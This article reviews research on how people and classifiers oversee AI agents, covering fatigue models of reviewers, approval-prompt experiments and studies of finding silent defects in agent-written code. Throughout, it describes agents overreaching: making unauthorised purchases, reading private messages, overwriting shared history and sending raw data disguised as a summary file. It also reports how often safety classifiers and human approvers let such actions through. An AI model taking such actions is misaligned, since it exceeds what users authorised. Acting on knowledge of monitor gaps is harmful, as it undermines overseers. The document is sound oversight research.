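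The same 125 actions support the opposite advice if one ignores fatigue. Turan assigned penalties to the guard's mistakes: 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for running one that needed approval and 50 for running one that should have been blocked. With a perfectly reliable reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, because the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. The advice to escalate less therefore depends heavily on a fatigue curve that nobody has fitted to data.

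The order of the actions also affects how many dangerous ones get through. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the session, about 52% of them would have gotten through under the formula at full escalation with C = 25. The reported 57% suggests that more of them came late, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

Turan also concedes that all the results come from one small set of actions labelled by one person. To gauge how much human raters would disagree, Turan had a language model label the set in three personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance). Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the number of "dangerous" actions depends a good deal on who labels them.

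The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, so Turan treats the shares that got through as lower bounds. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Fatigue can't make such a reviewer much less accurate, so withholding actions from her to prevent it would also help less.

### The earlier models: FALCON and DeCCaF

Turan does not claim to have invented the tiring reviewer and takes the idea from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of this work gives the person a fixed accuracy. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let it change with workload. In their framework, FALCON, the person first warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases she has handled,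 her accuracy is

w(n) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)(n/a)² up to case a, and

w(n) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + e^(k(n − b))) after it.

The reviewer's accuracy starts at w₀, peaks at w₁ on case a, and then falls to w₂. The midpoint of the decline is b, and k sets its steepness. One of the paper's example curves, for a 200-case session, starts at 90%, reaches 100% at case 10, falls to 85% by case 75 and is near 72% by case 100. Only cases that the system passes to her add to n, so each decision to defer affects how well she handles the next case.

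FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to defer to a person, within limits on the person's share. Zhang and colleagues tested it on four image sets, using randomly sampled fatigue curves. They scored each method by its average accuracy across all possible divisions of work between person and AI. FALCON scored 74.0 on a set of everyday images, against 71.0 for the best method that ignored fatigue. On colon tissue slides the gap was smaller, 84.1 against 83.2.

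More important for review policy, the benefit of sending the simulated person fewer cases depended on fatigue, as it does in Turan's study. When she barely tired, her accuracy stayed above 80% while the classifier's was about 65%, and dividing the work between them brought no improvement. With normal or rapid fatigue, dividing the work produced better results than either one alone.

In their paper on DeCCaF, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) gave each of nine simulated fraud analysts a maximum number of cases per batch. Within that limit, workload doesn't affect an analyst's chance of error. That chance depends on the details of the application and on the risk score from an automated alert system. Each analyst weights these factors differently, so their skill on different kinds of case varies.

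DeCCaF learns these strengths from past decisions, even if only one analyst saw each case. It then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors that keeps each analyst within their limit. On a data set of one million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

These analysts can't get worse as they review more cases, so the simulation can't test Turan's claim. It examines which reviewer should get which case. Alves and colleagues also designed the analysts so that each one's decisions would cost less on average than automatically rejecting every flagged application. An organisation that doesn't know whether its reviewers meet that standard can't take the 8.4% as a forecast.

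### Food-assistance payments in the United States

Another simulation uses real errors and simulates only the reviewers. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states that overpay or underpay by at least 6% of total benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses government audit records, which show where errors occurred, to simulate an additional check before payment. After caseworkers make the original decisions, the AI system flags possible errors and a reviewer decides whether each flag is right.

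Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to direct reviewers. A statistical model can rank cases by risk and leave the reviewer to search them, an AI system can flag specific discrepancies, or the agency can combine the two. The main assumptions are as follows:

- An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors there.
- The AI system flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file, and 80% of its flags are real errors.
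- Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) start at or above the 6% threshold. The table shows how many of them each approach brings below 6%, with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumptions | AI flags only | Risk ranking only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
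| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Poor human correction harms the combined approach slightly more than poor AI detection does. If the AI flags nothing in a case, a reviewer may still search it later. But if the AI flags a real error and the reviewer dismisses the flag, nobody looks at the case again. An agency could avoid this by also searching the unflagged parts of flagged cases. In the simulation, that brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold but usually cost more.

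Risk ranking alone costs about seven times as much as the combined approach in the median jurisdiction, but that ratio depends heavily on assumed review times and success rates. It falls to 2.8 if ordinary searches succeed as often as flag checks, and to 3.5 if an ordinary search takes 5 minutes instead of 10. Even 5 minutes may be too long, since Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, or less than 2.5 minutes for each. If the ratio kept shrinking in proportion to search time, it would drop below two, though such quick searches might miss more errors.

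The combined approach still cost less in most jurisdictions under every variation, so its advantage is fairly robust within the model. The size of that advantage is not robust, and neither is the performance of AI flags alone, which bring 14 to 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which kinds of error the AI system can detect.

These simulated reviewers don't tire, and their success rate stays the same however many false flags they have seen. A real reviewer who has dismissed a string of false flags might also dismiss a correct one. The simulation would then overstate the benefit of any approach that relies on flags.

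### An AI model as the reviewer

A simulation can use a language model as the reviewer instead of a formula. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check short briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The model could check a figure only by looking it up in the company's accounts, one line at a time, so the number of lookups measured its effort.

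Lijo first fixed the number of lookups and used 25 faulty briefs for each setting. The model caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. The first lookup helped more than the later ones because the model found the faulty line about twice as often as random choice would have.

These results give some support to the curve of diminishing returns that Bartolucci and Vivo assume for human checking, since a curve of that shape fitted Lijo's data slightly better than a straight line. But the fitted curve implies catch rates of about 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups, and the rate for three is far from the one in Lijo's data.

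In a second experiment, the model chose its own number of lookups. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty. Lijo also told it the true error rate. In 96% of reviews, the model made either no lookups or all nine, switching from none to nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the break-even point.

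In the third experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the model reviewing them that only 3% did. The model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs still contained a wrong figure. When the model had the true rate, no errors remained. Across the runs in this experiment, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors remained only when it didn't look up such a line. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped.

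Lijo writes that the experiment "says nothing directly about people". The model's instructions specified the costs of time and error, and its behaviour closely followed the resulting arithmetic. People at work rarely have such numbers, and they may look at a wrong figure without noticing the error. A fresh session of a language model also doesn't get tired, so the experiment can't measure how catch rates change with load. It can show how an automated reviewer would fail if its operator misjudged the system it checks. An experiment with people is needed to find out whether they also check less when they overestimate an AI system. Turan's use of personas to measure disagreement has the same limitation, since three versions of one model may agree more or less than three engineers would.

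### Which results survive a change of assumptions

Turan's optimum of 64% is not very robust to changes in the reviewer's schedule. If the same 125 actions arrive over five days, 25 a day, and the reviewer recovers overnight, as Zhang and colleagues assume in their model, her reliability never falls below 1.0 with C = 25. Escalating everything then lets no dangerous action through.

The threshold for escalating an action also depends on how quickly the reviewer tires. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of radiologists reading mammograms, whose catch rate (recall) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, or 0.12 percentage points per reading. Turan's reviewer loses 2 points per review once she starts to tire. At the radiologists' rate, if two-thirds of the next 100 actions are dangerous, one extra review at the start of a session causes about 0.08 additional misses over those actions. Escalation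 would then be worthwhile for any action with more than about a 10% chance of being dangerous, compared with 53% under Turan's curve. Reading mammograms is a different task from approving commands, so neither threshold is a safe guide for a real approval system.

The weaker claim that some items are not worth a reviewer's time holds up better. It requires only that reviewing one item has a downside for the others and that the system can pick out items unlikely to be wrong. That downside can arise without fatigue. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer never tires, but she skips low-risk drafts because checking them delays everything behind them.

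Testing one assumption at a time, as in the SNAP simulation, can miss combinations that matter. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated a software team's delivery process and tested each predicted effect under 600 randomly drawn sets of assumptions. In the main runs, when AI-generated code increased the number of changes, the time to deployment fell by 13% if reviewers had spare capacity and rose otherwise. Random draws test the model's numerical assumptions more rigorously, but every draw uses the same mechanisms. If the model doesn't include reviewers relaxing because an AI system has already screened the work, changing the numbers won't reveal that problem.

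Answers from real people test the formula more directly. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, based simulated reviewers on three people whose accuracy had changed while they labelled small images. With these simulated reviewers, a system that allowed for the changes beat one that did not by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with the three people's real answers, in their original order. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance.

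The simulation was therefore a good guide for this task, in which the researchers had measured each person's accuracy beforehand. Mou and colleagues ran a second simulation, of radiologists over a working week. They took the pattern of fatigue from a published study but exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible, so the gains in that simulation can't be used to estimate what a hospital would get.

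## Experiments on approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Turan's simulated reviewer stops every dangerous action when she is fresh and one in five when she is exhausted. Three experiments from 2026 tested real people. Each showed participants an agent's proposed actions one at a time, some of them harmful or unauthorised, and counted how many of those the participants refused. The catch rates range from under 14% to 76%, so anyone applying them to a real approval system needs to know why they differ.

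### One dangerous command per session

The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which a research vendor planted one clearly dangerous command partway through each of 1,053 testers' coding sessions. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. The vendor changed only the text of the approval prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Auto mode's classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action, judged the same commands.

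Anthropic reports the two totals and the number of commands that only the tester or only the classifier stopped. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. With over a thousand testers, the margin of error on the human rate is about two percentage points.

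The table also gives some idea of how much a person would add as a second check. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have stopped about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as the others, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Asking a tester about everything the classifier allowed would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, assuming the tester's attention stayed the same. Someone who answers three prompts a day may well read them more carefully than someone who answers a hundred.

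### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Anthropic published these figures in the post announcing that, a week later, new Claude Code sessions on several plans would start in auto mode. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial guide. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad. It reports exact counts, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but this is still the company's own account of a test that favoured its product.

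It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The post calls them professional testers, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that its chart caption calls them "paid developers". Willison finds it entirely believable that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The testers also had nothing at stake. The code wasn't theirs, and a command that would be disastrous on a company's servers may have seemed harmless in a test environment. Some testers may have read and understood the command but approved it because they thought nothing there was worth protecting. Their approvals count as misses, as do those of testers who clicked without reading.

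Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results can't show whether a minority of testers were consistently vigilant or whether everyone had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing. If some people are consistently vigilant, an employer could look for them and give them the job. If everyone has the same chance of noticing, it would have to change the job itself.

A more serious gap is that the post doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would also stop about 14% of the dangerous commands. The testers probably did better than that, since Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of permission prompts in real use. But those users are different people doing different work, and without the testers' own rate, nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones.

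### The decline over a session

The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The experiment measured the kind of decline that Turan had to assume. The proportional fall is similar, but Turan's simulated reviewer remains more reliable throughout than the testers were even early in a session.

The effect on a long session is easy to work out if one simplifies the decline. As an illustration, suppose that a person stops 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% of them afterwards. A session has 200 prompts, and one dangerous action is equally likely to turn up at any of them. The chance that the person stops it is

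(50/200) × 17% + (150/200) × 5% = 4.25% + 3.75% = 8%.

The chance would be 11% in a session of 100 prompts and 6.5% in one of 400. These figures are rough because they unrealistically assume that attention drops in a single step at prompt 50, and the experiment doesn't show what happens at prompt 200. Still, they suggest that the 13.6% average may be too high for long sessions. That average is much closer to the early rate than to the late one, which implies that most testers met the dangerous command fairly early.

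The decline could reflect which testers were still being tested as well as how tired they were. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so nobody was tested both early and late. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt before the dangerous command appeared may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and fast clickers would probably have missed more at any point. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to randomize when each tester sees the command, or plant several dangerous commands in each session.

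Whatever the cause, late in the experiment testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 5% of the time, hardly more often than Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts of any kind.

### What the classifier misses

The 89% rate applies to commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous. In March 2026, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any overreach that nobody noticed.

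The classifier works in two stages, and the March figures show the same trade-off between catching overreaching actions and avoiding false alarms that human reviewers face. The first stage is fast and errs towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the 10,000 ordinary actions that Anthropic drew from its employees' work. The second stage reasons about every action the first flags. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

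In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission for the agent to overwrite the shared project's history. The person who gave the instruction can judge such a case better because she knows what she meant. The August experiment did not test this advantage, because the vendor's planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester had asked for. Testers had to pay attention to recognise them, but did not need to know anyone's intentions.

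An independent test found that the classifier can do badly when permission is unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. In carrying them out, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones, partly because it lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 37% of the actions were such edits. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say that they tested a different workload from Anthropic's and that their results do not contradict its figures. The test dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. No human reviewers judged the same actions, so the test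 does not show whether people would have done better.

Anthropic's August post advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers rely on) themselves instead of using auto mode. The same post reports that people rarely stop dangerous commands, but the advice makes sense if reviewing one planned change to a live database is a different activity from answering the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon. The August experiment measured only how people respond to repeated prompts, so it provides no evidence that people are good at reviewing single planned changes.

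### Rules written in advance

If people pay too little attention to each prompt, they might do better by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Yan preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

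Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands: sorting the inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the trip plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The errands required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

One group answered a prompt for every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had escalated, which included all seven cases of overreach. Members of the third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), choosing for each kind whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

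| | Prompt for every action | Model chooses the prompts | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who answered a prompt for every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and refused about 60%. They also refused about 6% of the required actions (their false alarm rate) and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

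This group looks less careful than it was because 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many people would welcome it. The group refused the other six actions 68% of the time. A catch rate for overreach therefore depends partly on whether users mind the extra help as much as the researcher does.

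After adjustment, the group that wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group prompted for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). It also blocked less than the group whose prompts the model chose, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules failed mainly because participants seldom used them to allow or block actions automatically. They chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. The clearest case is reading private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts in this simulated day without blocking any required action, yet 23 of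 the 35 participants chose "ask first" and only 10 chose "never".

The 66.8% approval rate is not directly comparable with the 40.3% in the first group, because participants could use rules to block actions they were sure they didn't want, and those easy refusals never appeared as prompts. But this can't explain the whole difference. If every automatic block counts as a refusal and every automatic run as an approval, the group that wrote rules still let through 60% of all overreach, compared with 40% in the group that had to answer for every action. Yan's data can't show why. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk and looked less closely at the remaining prompts.

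Participants also approved some actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the session, they had said how an assistant should handle various examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" was later asked to approve a matching action, and in 24 of these they approved it. All three groups still gave high ratings for how much control they felt they had, and the rule-writers' ratings did not differ reliably from the others'. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its approval system works by asking users how much control they feel they have.

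Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but writing them took around half a minute, and the total saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance. Over months of use, the prompts saved would add up, while the rules would only have to be set up once.

Yan recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar in the original random sample, where that group had only 16 members and blocked 25 points less overreach than under full prompting. No participant's money or messages were at risk. The four categories were also broad, so "ask first" may have been the only sensible choice for people who wanted to allow some purchases and not others.

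### Four screens for the same request

Reviewers can also miss a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only this last step cannot know that the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to keep private.

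Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around the outcome. For example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

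After two practice trials, each volunteer judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The table shows catch rates, false alarm rates and d′, which measures how well reviewers tell harmful items from harmless ones and is calculated from each group's pooled rates. Volunteers rated their own workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more demanding work.

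| Screen | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Median time per decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact command details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Instructions and log arranged by outcome | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

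Volunteers with more information stopped more unsafe requests. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the short description and 29 of 120 with the outcome screen. With the outcome screen, they also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 compared with 10.

The rise in d′ shows that the better screens helped people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. But the volunteers also became more willing to object, with the criterion c falling from 0.75 to 0.19. If those with the outcome screen had been as reluctant to object as those with the short description, they would have stopped about 55% of unsafe requests and refused about 5% of legitimate ones. Better discrimination alone therefore explains about a third of the improvement in the catch rate. The rest came from a greater willingness to refuse, which an organisation might produce more easily with a stern instruction, but which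 would also block more legitimate work.

The evidence for arranging the log by outcome is weaker than the evidence for providing a log at all. After adjustment, the outcome screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log in time order, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It saved about five seconds per decision. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests on each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. They did not preregister the analysis, and with 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful or careless volunteers could have noticeably changed the results.

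The study also assumed that the statement of the outcome was correct. In practice, software has to work out the outcome by tracking where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the researchers' tracking software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. A reviewer who trusted the software completely would be worse off in the seven missed cases than one who saw no statement, because the statement would make a harmful action look safe.

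The outcome screen also takes longer to review. Two hundred prompts a day would take about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with about 54 minutes with the short description. Few developers would accept an extra hour of approvals a day. If they had to, they would probably start skimming, and the catch rate would fall below 76%. The outcome screen is therefore better suited to a few consequential requests than to every command.

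### Why the catch rates differ

| Experiment | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were harmful or unauthorised | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, over 50 for some | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, prompt for every action | 18 | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, arranged by outcome | 12 | 50% | 76% | 14% |

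The number of prompts explains only part of this range. Anthropic's testers got worse after many prompts, but even early in a session they stopped only 17%, far below the 45% that volunteers stopped with the least informative screen.

The base rate of violations is a likelier cause. In the two smaller experiments, between 39% and 70% of the prompts deserved a refusal, depending on the group, so participants soon learned that refusing was a normal part of the task. A tester who had approved forty harmless prompts had learned that refusing was rarely needed. Hossain and colleagues warn that getting used to approving becomes the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how common violations are. None of the three experiments did so directly. Yan's study has one relevant comparison. When the model chose which actions produced a prompt, 70% of the prompts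 were for overreach, compared with 39% when every action produced one. Participants refused no more often when overreach was more common, although both rates are far higher than in most real work.

Even if the volunteers' rates stayed the same when unsafe requests were rarer, few of their refusals would be justified. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, about 5% of refusals with the outcome screen would be correct. Reviewers would probably notice how often their refusals were wrong and become more reluctant to object, which would lower the catch rate.

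Even an attentive reviewer can miss harm that isn't visible. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the data involved, so participants could judge it from the prompt. Real prompts are often less informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, links 31 of them to approval prompts that gave users too little information. Its example is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Reviewers can also approve an action when the harm is visible, as 86% of Anthropic's testers did, although they could have recognised the danger from the text of the command.

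Most of Anthropic's testers may not have been looking for danger, because they had come to do a coding task and the prompts interrupted it. Participants in the other two experiments only had to decide what the agent could do. Yan told them to act as if they were supervising a new assistant. Yan also asked them eight questions before they started, and five of these described an assistant doing something the user had not requested, such as reading private messages or making an optional purchase. Participants then saw very similar actions during the simulated day. The questions amounted to a warning about what to look for and probably raised the catch rate. A developer at work gets no such warning and has her own task to finish, so her situation is more like that of Anthropic's testers.

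None of the three experiments put anything of the participants' own at risk, so stakes can't account for much of the difference between them. Real work may still differ from all three because the stakes are higher. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. People said they examine an agent's actions more closely when the consequences are serious, and less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. If these accounts are accurate, people with their own code at risk should do better than the testers did.

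*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four per cent said they often did so for at least one type, and 21% said they often did so when the action was reading passwords or other sensitive files. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

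Developers reported these habits themselves, and a survey can't show what caused them. People who work on critical systems may rely on later tests and approvals to catch mistakes. Heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, although the link between awareness of incidents and careless approval remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careful habits in reviewing code did not carry over to approving actions. Among developers who carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some of its actions without a close look.

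## Experiments on finding hidden errors in an agent's work

A reviewer checking an agent's finished work has no single action to focus on, as she would with an approval prompt. The agent may hand over two hundred lines of code that pass their tests but contain a silent defect. To find it, she has to guess what might be wrong, run a test or read the lines that would show whether her guess is right, and understand the result. In three experiments from 2026, people missed roughly half of the errors or more.

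### A refund that the code ignores

A task from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty. Participants asked a coding agent to write a function that works out what each member of a club owes. Approved charges should add to the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should have no effect. The agent's code treats refunds like cancellations and ignores them. A simplified version of the faulty code might look like this:

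```python
total = 0
for charge in charges:
    if charge["status"] == "approved":
        total += charge["amount"]
```

These lines look correct because the mistake is a missing instruction to subtract refunds. The table shows three ways to test the code, using invented amounts.

| Test | Input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a basic example | $40 approved, $25 approved | $65 | $65 |
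| Try a cancelled charge | $40 approved, $15 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
| Try an equal refund | $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

Only the refund test exposes the defect. Rerunning the basic example is a generic check that the code will pass every time, and the cancelled charge tests a real requirement, but not the one the agent got wrong. A $10 refund would also expose the defect, but with an equal refund the reviewer can see at once that the answer should be zero. She still has to recognise that $40 is wrong. After correcting the code, she should rerun all three tests in case the fix broke something else.

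Asking an AI system to "check the code" is also a generic check, and how well it works depends on the kind of error. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as off-by-one page numbering, in every run. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular field and the models had no written specification, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An agent that has misunderstood a refund rule may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own work.

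### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 students and working professionals who regularly used AI. The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. Some did this on purpose, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One realised it when an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees also described long exchanges in which they kept typing "yes" or "fix this" without thinking, so a user who responds often is not necessarily checking the work carefully.

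In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and failed visibly in two. Participants had to run automatic checks and get a pass before moving on. Code with silent defects passed these checks, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

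They readily noticed the visible failures, which came with a comment explaining the problem. But they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Omits people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
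| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, and another six could have given a very different figure. The defect in the class times task was a single wrong comparison sign, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". It would show up only when one class starts exactly as another ends. In the billing task, the brief mentioned refunds, which may have suggested the right test.

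After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before (about 92% of the time before the feedback and 91% after), but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they interpreted the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work seldom learn so quickly what they have missed, so the 28% rate may be closer to what they would achieve.

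A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each participant did before handing in the code. The table shows how far each of the 71 reviews got.

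| What happened | Reviews | Defect fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 | No |
| Participant added only generic checks | 23 | No |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but not the actual defect | 5 | No |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | No |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 | No |
| Participant produced evidence, recognised the defect and fixed it | 26 | Yes |
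| Participant fixed the defect without a targeted test | 2 | Yes |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had evidence that could have revealed the defect. Most of these participants made extra checks, but these were too general or aimed at the wrong risk. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they had revealing evidence, compared with 2 of the 36 where they did not. Showing reviewers which requirements nobody has tested yet would therefore probably help more than telling them to check more. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest tools that do this, but they did not test any.

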